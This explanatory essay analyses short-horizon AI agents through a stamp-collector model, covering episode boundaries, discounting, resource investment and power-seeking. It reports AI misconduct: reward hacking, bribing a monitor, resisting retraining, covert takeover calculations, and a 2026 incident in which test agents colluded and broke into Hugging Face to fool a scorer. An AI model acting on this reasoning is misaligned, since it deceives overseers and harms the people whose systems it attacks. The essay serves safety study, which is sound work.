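At the start, the collector values the larger parcel at about 13.9 and the smaller at 13.4, so it reserves the larger one. If neither has arrived after an hour, the larger is worth 15.4 and the smaller 16, so it swaps. The earlier collector would approve of this, since it would have made the same swap with the same information. If it bound itself to its first choice, it would get about 0.3 fewer stamps on average.

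### What counts as the episode

Developers can't settle where an episode ends just by calling each day an episode. Carlsmith distinguishes between the intuitive episode and the incentivized episode. The intuitive episode is a natural-looking unit, such as a game of chess, that developers call an episode and reward at its end. The incentivized episode is the span over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimize. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July 2023, the incentivized episode could be much shorter than six months, but it can't be longer, because no update responds to anything that happens after 1 July.

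The two spans can differ even when the choice of unit looks obvious. A language model predicts text one token (a short piece of text) at a time, but as Carlsmith understands it, training also rewards the model for doing computation at one token that helps it predict later ones. The incentivized episode would then be longer than a single prediction, even if someone intuitively treats each prediction as an episode. An outer loop that copies the best-scoring learners, like the one that favoured cooperation between episodes, can also make the incentivized episode longer than the intuitive one. Carlsmith worries that readers will confuse the two meanings of "episode" and feel too comfortable about how far ahead training encourages a model to look. He recommends examining the details of the training process and running experiments.

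Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action. This set need not match a single transcript. If developers reward a model separately for checking its own work, the work and the checking are separate episodes. If they give one reward for the combined output of several transcripts, those transcripts belong to the same episode.

An AI that wants reward in its current episode has to guess when that episode ends. Suppose the collector thinks its episode has a 70% chance of lasting one day and a 30% chance of lasting a week. It values the press at 60 + 0.3 × 10,000 = 3,060 and ordinary collecting at 100 + 0.3 × 100 = 130, so it builds the press, even if its developers reward each day separately.

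Redwood Research considers how long an AI assumes its episode will last key to how dangerous it is. An AI that expects its reward after building one training environment probably has no time to seize power before then, but one that regards its whole deployment as a single episode might have enough time.

After training, there may be no reward at all. An AI might still act as though it were in training, however strong the evidence that it isn't. If it wants only reward, this doesn't change its choices. Suppose the collector thinks there is only a 1% chance that it is in training. The trader's offers are then worth 0.01 and 0.012 instead of 1 and 1.2, and it still waits. But suppose it also has a slight aversion to cheating, worth 0.1 stamps, and can cheat to gain 1 stamp of reward. It behaves honestly if it discounts that stamp to 0.01, but cheats if it acts as though it were certainly in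 training.

### Which step the agent is at

An agent can know how long its episode is without knowing which step it is at. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a variant of its button example in which pressing gives the agent +1 now but gives −10 to every agent past step 1,000. An agent that knows it is at step 400 presses the button. For an agent that has probability q of already being past step 1,000, the expected value of pressing is 1 − 10q, so it refrains when q is above 10%.

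Suppose the agent knows only the length of the whole run and is equally likely to be at any step. In a run of 1,100 steps, q is about 9% and it presses. In any run longer than 1,111 steps, it refrains. Telling it which step it is at would make it press at step 400, so it refrains because it doesn't know its position, not because it cares about later agents.

This calculation assumes that an agent past step 1,000 suffers the penalty from its own press. If only earlier presses could hurt it, a causal agent would press regardless, and only an agent that treats similar agents' choices as linked to its own might refrain. Linked choices could also make the deterrent much stronger. If 1,000 earlier agents all press and the penalties add up, an agent past step 1,000 loses 10,000, so a 0.01% chance of being past that step would be enough to deter pressing.

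One proposal meant to remove this effect is a deliberately limited decision theory, under which an agent never doubts which agent it is. A commenter under *Open Problems with Myopia* replied that certainty isn't enough, because an agent could be certain that it is in a simulation. Developers would need it to believe, roughly, that ordinary humans made it and that no other intelligence arranged those humans. The commenter doubted that anyone can yet shape an AI's beliefs so precisely. Another suggestion is for the agent to plan using only the most likely account of the world. In a run of 1,200 steps, it would then press the button, ignoring the 17% chance that it is past step 1,000. But this fails if the troublesome possibility is also the most likely one.

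### Whose reward counts

The collector may also be unsure whether its reward depends on this run alone or on all copies of the model. Suppose that in the time it takes to collect 1.5 stamps, it could instead write a list of dealers that will bring each of ten other copies one extra stamp. If there is a 20% chance that developers add the copies' stamps to its own, the list is worth an expected 0.2 × 10 = 2 stamps, which is more than 1.5, so it writes the list. If those copies run tomorrow, the collector is giving up stamps today for stamps tomorrow, even though it is sure that its own run ends tonight.

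*Open Problems with Myopia* gives a more extreme example, in which two short-sighted agents, Alice and Bob, play a game like the prisoner's dilemma. They get 1 each if both cooperate and −1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the game swaps their actions, so that Alice plays Bob's choice and Bob plays Alice's. If Bob cooperates, Alice now averages (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If Bob defects, she averages 0.5 by cooperating and −1 by defecting. The same is true for Bob, so both do better by cooperating, even though neither cares about the other.

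In the case of the copies, the AI might be unsure how developers calculate the reward. The developers could settle this factual question by explaining the calculation, if the AI believed them. But the AI might also be unsure what its own goal refers to. More information about the training might not resolve that doubt, because the AI's idea of itself can drift from one run to the whole model.

It has no reason in either case to start counting every copy fully. A collector that did so would give up 9 stamps so that each of the ten copies could get one. By its present estimate, that trade is worth −9 + 2 = −7.

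### Small chances of very large payoffs

With a hard cut-off at midnight, the collector ignores even the largest payoff tomorrow, but only if it is certain that its episode ends then. If it gives the episode a one-in-a-million chance of continuing, it values a billion stamps tomorrow as much as 1,000 today. An agent that never rules anything out therefore behaves like one that discounts the future, even if its preferences have a hard cut-off.

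An agent that is unsure of the risk of the episode ending discounts later payoffs more slowly than one that is sure the risk is high, so it can give much more weight to a distant payoff.

The expected value of waiting can even grow without limit. Suppose an investment doubles the collector's stamps every day, and the episode has a 60% chance of surviving each night. Waiting another day multiplies the expected value by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so the collector always waits. A single stamp left for 30 days has an expected value of about 237, but the episode has only about a 1-in-4.5-million chance of lasting that long. The collector will almost certainly end up with nothing, without ever changing its mind.

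A small chance of release is a payoff of this kind, and an AI might deceive its developers to get it. *Open Problems with Myopia* adds that the AI may be unsure whether its training is already over.

An episode that seems to be over could also reopen. Redwood Research considers an AI that monitors another AI for misbehaviour. The watched AI might convince the monitor that, after seizing control, it will reward the monitor for having stayed silent. Redwood Research suggests that developers could avoid keeping records of the monitor's work, so that nobody could later train on them, though it isn't clear how the monitor would weigh other rewards that a powerful AI could give it. More speculatively, a short-sighted AI might come to believe that a future AI is simulating it and will reward it for helping with a takeover, a possibility Redwood Research credits to Carlsmith.

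Capping the agent's utility answers part of this problem. Suppose the collector doesn't care about stamps beyond the first 1,000 in an episode. A one-in-a-million chance of any number of stamps is then worth at most 0.001. But the collector will still build the press if the chance of continuing is above about 4.8%:

Press: 60(1 − p) + 1,000p

No press: 100(1 − p) + 200p

Here p is the chance that the episode runs through tomorrow. The cap has raised the threshold from about 0.4%, which helps if the developers can make a longer episode very unlikely. It doesn't help if the collector sees a 30% chance of a week-long episode, or if it can prepare for the future without giving anything up.

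Training might produce something like a cap by itself. Redwood Research notes that common methods limit how much one update can change the probability of an action, usually to around 20%. Beyond that point, a larger reward doesn't strengthen the behaviour more. An AI that gives up moderate rewards for a small chance of enormous ones may therefore lose out to one that stops caring about reward above some level.

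A cap can also leave an agent with little or nothing more to gain in the short term. Redwood Research describes an AI that wants to keep its influence on how the model behaves. Once developers have deployed it and it can't gain much more influence soon, a small regard for later influence may start to guide its decisions. Similarly, if the collector cares about only 100 stamps a day and has them by four in the afternoon, it can spend the evening on a press without losing anything today. Any chance that the episode will continue is enough reason to do this, as long as the press makes tomorrow's 100 stamps more certain.

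### When uncertainty gives a reason to change

An uncertain end leads the collector to plan further ahead, but usually gives it no reason to change its preferences. The proof that it gains nothing by becoming patient still works if v(p) weights each stamp by the chance that it will count. Suppose the trader offers 1 stamp now or 2 tomorrow, with a 40% chance that the episode continues. A fully patient version would wait for the 2 stamps. The present collector already weights them by their 40% chance of counting, so it values them at 0.8, and G = 0.8 − 1 = −0.2.

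Uncertainty does give the collector a reason to care what it becomes after midnight. When it was sure the episode would end, it didn't mind any change that took effect later. With a 40% chance of continuing, a change that would stop it from collecting tomorrow loses it 0.4 × 100 = 40 stamps on average. It would give up to 40 stamps today to prevent that change, so its developers might find it harder to retrain.

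The collector has a reason to change itself if it would otherwise fail to learn from surviving each night. Fedus and colleagues approximate hyperbolic discounting by training many value estimates, each with its own discount factor, and combining them. Suppose the collector combined its estimates in the same proportions every day, ignoring the evidence from each night it survived. On Tuesday it would take the 16 stamps instead of waiting for the 30, and Monday's collector would gain 2 by correcting this in advance.

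The same problem arises if the collector is unsure how steeply it should discount, rather than how long it will last. The average over possible discount rates can have the same hyperbolic shape, but surviving until Tuesday doesn't help the collector learn which rate is right. Halevy notes that a constant but unknown discount rate leads to inconsistent choices. Dasgupta and Maskin describe a related problem, in which evolution may have given animals an urge to switch to the sooner reward because rewards often come early in nature. When the dates are fixed, that urge misleads them, so they can benefit from committing themselves in advance. Training could presumably leave an AI with a similar urge.

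A collector that can't tell when one episode ends and another begins may also want its later self to be more patient. Suppose again that it thinks there is a 30% chance that its episode is the whole week, and that it learns nothing more about this overnight. On Monday it considers a task that uses up 6 stamps on Tuesday and returns 8 on Wednesday. Both days count equally if the episode is the week, and neither counts if it is only Monday, so Monday's collector values the task at 0.3 × (8 − 6) = 0.6.

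Tuesday's collector is sure that Tuesday counts but thinks there is only a 30% chance that Wednesday does. It values the task at −6 + 0.3 × 8 = −3.6 and refuses. Monday's collector would therefore give up as much as 0.6 stamps to make Tuesday's collector weigh the two days equally. If Monday's collector were certain that each day was a separate episode, it would give up nothing. Even when it is uncertain, it has no reason to make Tuesday's collector care about the following week, because neither of the episodes it considers possible lasts that long.

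## Acquiring resources within a short horizon

Suppose the stamp collector is again certain that its episode ends at midnight, and cares about nothing after that. It can still use money, computing power or access to a dealer's accounts. If these bring in more stamps by midnight than it loses while acquiring them, it will acquire them without becoming any more patient. The collector turned down the printing press because the press would take up much of today and print its 10,000 stamps tomorrow, but it would build a press this morning if printing could start at noon.

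### Investing first and collecting later

A simple model shows when this kind of investment is worthwhile. The collector has H steps left before midnight and starts with one unit of resources. In each step it can either collect one stamp per unit of resources, without using any up, or invest, which increases its resources by a fraction g.

The collector does best to invest first. If it collected in one step and invested in the next, it could swap the two steps, end up with the same resources, and have more of them when it collected. So it only has to decide how many steps to invest. After k steps of investment it has (1 + g)^k units and H − k steps in which to use them, so its total at midnight is

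(1 + g)^k × (H − k)

Without investing, it gets H stamps. With one step of investment, it gets (1 + g)(H − 1), which is more than H if

g > 1/(H − 1)

The same test applies at each later step, with H replaced by the number of steps left. The collector therefore keeps investing while more than 1 + 1/g steps remain, and then switches to collecting.

With ten steps left, the threshold is 1/9, or about 11%. If g is 0.1, investing never increases the total, because investing for one step would give the collector 1.1 × 9 = 9.9 stamps instead of 10. If g is 0.5, the collector invests for seven steps, which gives it about 17 units, and collects about 51 stamps in the last three. Investing for eight steps gives the same total.

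| Steps left | Stamps without investing | Best total if g = 0.1 | Best total if g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 6.75 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 51 |
| 20 | 20 | 26 | 2,956 |
| 40 | 40 | 174 | 9.8 million |

The largest figures assume that growth never slows down, but a real collector would soon run out of dealers or stamps.

The collector still has no reason to become patient. With ten steps left and g = 0.5, a patient version would invest in every step, to have more resources tomorrow, and would have no stamps at midnight. So V(change) = 0, V(stay) = 51 and G = −51. But both versions invest for the first seven steps, so an observer couldn't tell them apart during that time. By midnight the patient version would have about 58 units and the short-sighted one 17, because the patient version's resources would have grown for only three more steps.

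Those 17 units remain after midnight. Today's collector has no further use for them, but giving them back would take time that it could spend collecting. If tomorrow's collector inherits them and also has ten steps, it will turn them into about 292. After a week at this rate, the collectors would have over 400 million units, although each one's goal covered only its own day. A commenter in the 2019 discussion of short-sighted AIs also argued that a series of plans, each meant to make as many paperclips as possible in the next few minutes, could still end up dangerous.

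A short horizon can even make some ways of getting resources more attractive. Suppose the collector can spend its first step breaking into a dealer's account, which doubles its resources for the rest of the day, and the dealer won't notice until morning. The collector then ends the day with about 68 stamps instead of 51. A patient collector would also count what it could lose when the dealer finds out.

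### Discounting and cheap growth

An agent with a constant discount factor γ has no last step, but a similar rule applies. If it collects with one unit of resources from now on, the stamps are worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). If it invests for one step first, it has 1 + g times as many resources, but every stamp comes one step later. The total is then γ(1 + g)/(1 − γ), so investing pays if

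γ(1 + g) > 1

Investing is worthwhile for a discounting agent only if resources grow faster than the agent discounts. For γ = 0.9, g has to be above about 11%, the same threshold as for an agent with ten steps left. The thresholds match because the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is ten steps, and substituting it for H in 1/(H − 1) gives exactly the discounting agent's threshold. If growth never slowed, a discounting agent above the threshold would keep investing and never collect anything.

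For an agent with a half-life, acquiring resources is worthwhile only if they double in less than one half-life. This fits the earlier estimate that an AI won't pursue a prize worth 2^100 paperclips if it takes more than 100 half-lives to get, because resources that double faster than once per half-life grow by a factor of 2^100 in fewer than 100 half-lives.

The 2019 commenter thought we would be safer if the AI's power grew more slowly than it discounts the future, but only if it could use its power for only one thing at a time. If it can use power to gain both more power and more paperclips, with little loss of either, both will grow exponentially. For example, a program that searches for stamps might also save the addresses of the dealers it finds, which makes the next search faster.

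To include this in the model, let an investment step use up only a share c of the stamps the collector could have collected in that step. The first investment then pays if

g × (H − 1) > c

When c is 1, this is the same threshold as before. When c is 0.05 and there are ten steps left, growth of 0.6% is enough. When c is zero, any growth is worth having as long as there is at least one more step to use it. At g = 0.1, a collector that can grow while it collects gets about 16 stamps in ten steps instead of 10. Steeper discounting wouldn't stop the collector from growing, because it gives up nothing now for what it gains later.

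### How many steps fit into a day

H is measured in actions, not hours or days. With a ten-hour horizon, an AI that acts once a minute has 600 steps, so growth of 0.17% per step is enough for the first investment to be worthwhile, even though a person can't build up much in that time.

Acting faster helps an AI only if it also makes its resources grow faster. If the AI grows by improving its own software or trading online, working ten times as fast might let it fit nearly ten times as much investment into an afternoon. But if it has to wait for a delivery of new computers, extra actions only divide the same growth into smaller steps. So an AI that expects its reward in an hour has little use for a factory, but it might gain from a better program, a larger share of the computers it already runs on, or more copies of itself. If it can double its copies at each step, investing is worthwhile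 whenever it has more than two steps left.

It is hard to judge how much power an AI will want if we know only its horizon in hours, because a fast AI could complete several rounds of growth in the time a slow one takes to do one useful action.

### What the discount factor does to power-seeking

The collector clearly benefits from growth because it wants as many stamps as possible. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study agents with many different goals. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging over possible reward functions R:

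POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent could get starting from situation s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can't control it. The factor in front keeps the measure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

One of their examples compares three positions. Each position, and each neighbour it leads to, has a random reward between 0 and 1:

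- At a dead end, the agent can only stay where it is. Its POWER is 1/2, the average of one random reward.
- On the left, the agent can stay or visit one neighbour, but it has to come straight back. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).
- On the right, the agent can stay or move to a neighbour and remain there. Its POWER is 2/3, the average of the better of two random rewards.

When γ is close to 0, the left and right positions are equally good, because only the next step counts and both offer a choice of two rewards for it. When γ is close to 1, the left position's POWER falls to about 0.58, because the agent can collect a better neighbour's reward only every other step. Turner and colleagues prove that, for most ways of distributing the rewards, the right position has at least as much POWER as the left at every discount factor.

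The discount factor also affects what the agent does. Suppose it starts at a fork between the left and right branches. At γ = 0, it goes wherever the next reward is higher. If the rewards are independent and come from the same distribution, it is equally likely to go either way. So complete short-sightedness removes the tendency to choose the branch with more options, though the agent still takes that branch half the time. Similarly, in the investment model, an agent with only one step left never invests.

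An agent needs only a little foresight to have a reason to seek power, but it may seek a different kind of power than a patient agent would. Turner and colleagues show that if an agent can move back and forth between two situations in one step, the POWER of those situations differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards range from 0 to 1. At γ = 0.99, that is at most 0.01, so being one step away from a resource is nearly as good as having it. At γ = 0.1, the limit is 0.9. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that short-sighted optimal agents might tend to accumulate short-term power, while very patient ones might tend to accumulate long-term power.

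These results are about optimal behaviour under most reward functions, so we can't use them to predict what a particular trained AI will do. For example, an agent that gets reward only at the dead end does best by going there. Turner and colleagues leave extending the theory to AIs that learn for future work, and they make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible.

### Taking control to make a reward certain

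Many rewards have a maximum, and an AI that wants the maximum reward on one task doesn't need vast computing power to get it. But in its May 2026 analysis of AIs that want reward or something like it, Redwood Research argues that a sufficiently capable one might take control anyway, because people are unpredictable and taking control could be more reliable than depending on them to provide the reward.

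Redwood Research shares some of the scepticism about whether wanting reward in one episode would directly motivate an AI to take over the entire world. But it thinks the AI might only have to steer the project in a direction the developers didn't want, if earlier AIs had produced work that looked good but left the developers with little idea of what was going on.

The AI's decision depends on how likely it is to get the reward in each case. Let q be the chance that it gets the reward if it leaves people in charge, s the chance that an attempt to take control succeeds, and f the chance that it gets the reward even if the attempt fails. If success guarantees the reward, the AI makes the attempt when

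s + (1 − s)f > q

Suppose q is 90%. If a failed attempt always loses the reward, the AI needs a better than 90% chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile. Developers could make an attempt less tempting by making the reward more certain. At q = 99%, the AI would need a better than 99% chance. Redwood Research proposes a similar approach called satiation, in which developers would credibly give such AIs most of what they want as long as they appear to cooperate. Redwood warns that this might make the AIs less useful or strengthen any ambitious goals they have, and that it won't work indefinitely as AIs become more capable.

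The AI needs a much smaller chance of success if it can fail and still be rewarded. For example, if f is 80%, a chance above 50% is enough. A short-horizon AI could easily be in this position, because a punishment that comes after its horizon doesn't matter to it. Redwood Research expects many such AIs to make brazen attempts to rescue a failing task, since they care too little about eventually getting caught. These attempts could give developers an early warning, but training against every attempt they notice may favour AIs that are more careful and have longer-term aims.

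The main obstacle to taking control is the limited number of actions in an episode. An AI that wants reward only in its own episode can't count on help from AIs in other episodes, because they want their own reward. Redwood Research therefore suggests giving such AIs smaller tasks. Instead of asking one AI to advance the frontier of AI capabilities, developers could ask many AIs to each improve a particular part of the training process with a small share of the budget. These AIs would coordinate less well, much as a bureaucracy is less efficient than a small team.

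An AI could also try something less ambitious that takes far fewer steps than a takeover, such as starting an unmonitored copy of itself to explore the developers' systems. Redwood Research worries that such a copy might decide to go much further, since it would already have broken the rules and would have time to think. Redwood also doubts that AIs capable of taking over would still want only reward, because competition and reflection may both favour more ambitious goals.

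### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed account of their reasoning is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

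METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. It had an AI label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 66 as more broadly interested in getting shared infrastructure or login details, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. An agent could have several labels, and METR didn't have time to check them closely.

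This looks a lot like seeking control for the sake of a near-term score. Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of a flaw in the test. For them, q was close to zero, so even a small chance of fooling the scorer was better than nothing. The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. They had already worked out answers that would have passed, so much of their search for power, which was meant to make those answers look legitimate, was unnecessary.

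The incident also shows how much agents can do in a short time. Within about three hours of the first message on their main message board, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. Some had large enough budgets to run for many days, so even an agent that cared only about its own task could have had time to make a long series of investments. But METR didn't see them find a general way to fool the scorer in the period it studied, and many of them stopped abruptly on 12 July, so it isn't clear that their effort would have succeeded.

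The agents' horizon is harder to determine. Some protected their own scores. One dropped a plan to tamper with the scoring because it estimated that tampering had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its own result. Others ran experiments that were likely to make them fail, so that the rest could learn from the results. One set up a way to send information that it would never see itself, and described this as altruistic.

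The second group seems to have cared about more than its own reward, but there are other explanations. An agent that thinks it has already failed gives up nothing by helping. One agent with a large budget left hesitated to end its run to help the group, then reasoned that its own utility might already be near zero. Some agents may also have treated requests from others as instructions. A researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

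Even if the agents cared about each other's scores, this would show only that they cared about more than one run. All the runs took place within the same few days, so the agents may not have cared about anything later. An interest in the scorer doesn't settle whether they did, because, as OpenAI notes, an AI may want a grader's approval only to avoid modification or gain influence later.

METR did not investigate how training produced this behaviour, so we can't learn from its report how long an episode the agents had learned to expect, or whether they had learned to care about anything beyond it. METR also relied heavily on AI to analyse the records, and warns that this may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was. To learn about the agents' horizon, researchers could take an agent that can still pass its own test and make it choose between passing and helping agents that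 will run next month.

### Keeping the payoff out of reach

Developers could also try to ensure that outside resources can't help the agent before the horizon, as in the sealed-room design, where the agent's episode ends when the human operator opens the door. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) prove that such an agent will probably eventually stop seeking power in the outside world.

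The proof depends on several assumptions:

- No information leaves the room while the door is closed, and nobody tampers with the computer.
- The true account of the world is among those the agent considers possible.
- Any sufficiently accurate account in which the agent's effects on the outside world change its reward for the same episode takes more memory than the true one.

The agent gives less weight to accounts that need more memory during an episode. Cohen and colleagues show that, as this penalty grows, the chance that the agent eventually plans only with harmless accounts approaches 1. Their evidence for the memory assumption is limited. Among the better programs on a public leaderboard for learning agents, those that worked in larger environments used more memory.

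The proof doesn't cover the period before the agent has settled on a harmless account. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will quickly learn that opening the door ends its reward, long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans for the outside world. Their algorithm also needs far too much computing power to run.

Even inside the room, the agent has some reason to seek power over the operator. It gains by convincing the operator, whether or not its answers are correct. It might also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, though Cohen and colleagues point out that the operator could defeat such a threat by doing nothing after leaving. The design is no use for an AI whose job requires acting in the outside world, such as the stamp collector, which buys from dealers.

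The method in *MONA* works through training instead, by rewarding each action according to an overseer's approval. *MONA* tests the method on handling loan applications, moving around simple grid worlds, and writing software by test-driven development, in which the tests come before the code. It concludes that the method can reduce multi-step reward hacking.

With this method, an overseer could reward the collector for installing a better search program but not for breaking into a dealer's account, even if both brought in the same number of stamps. But an overseer who approved of whatever seemed likely to bring in the most stamps would reward the break-in too.
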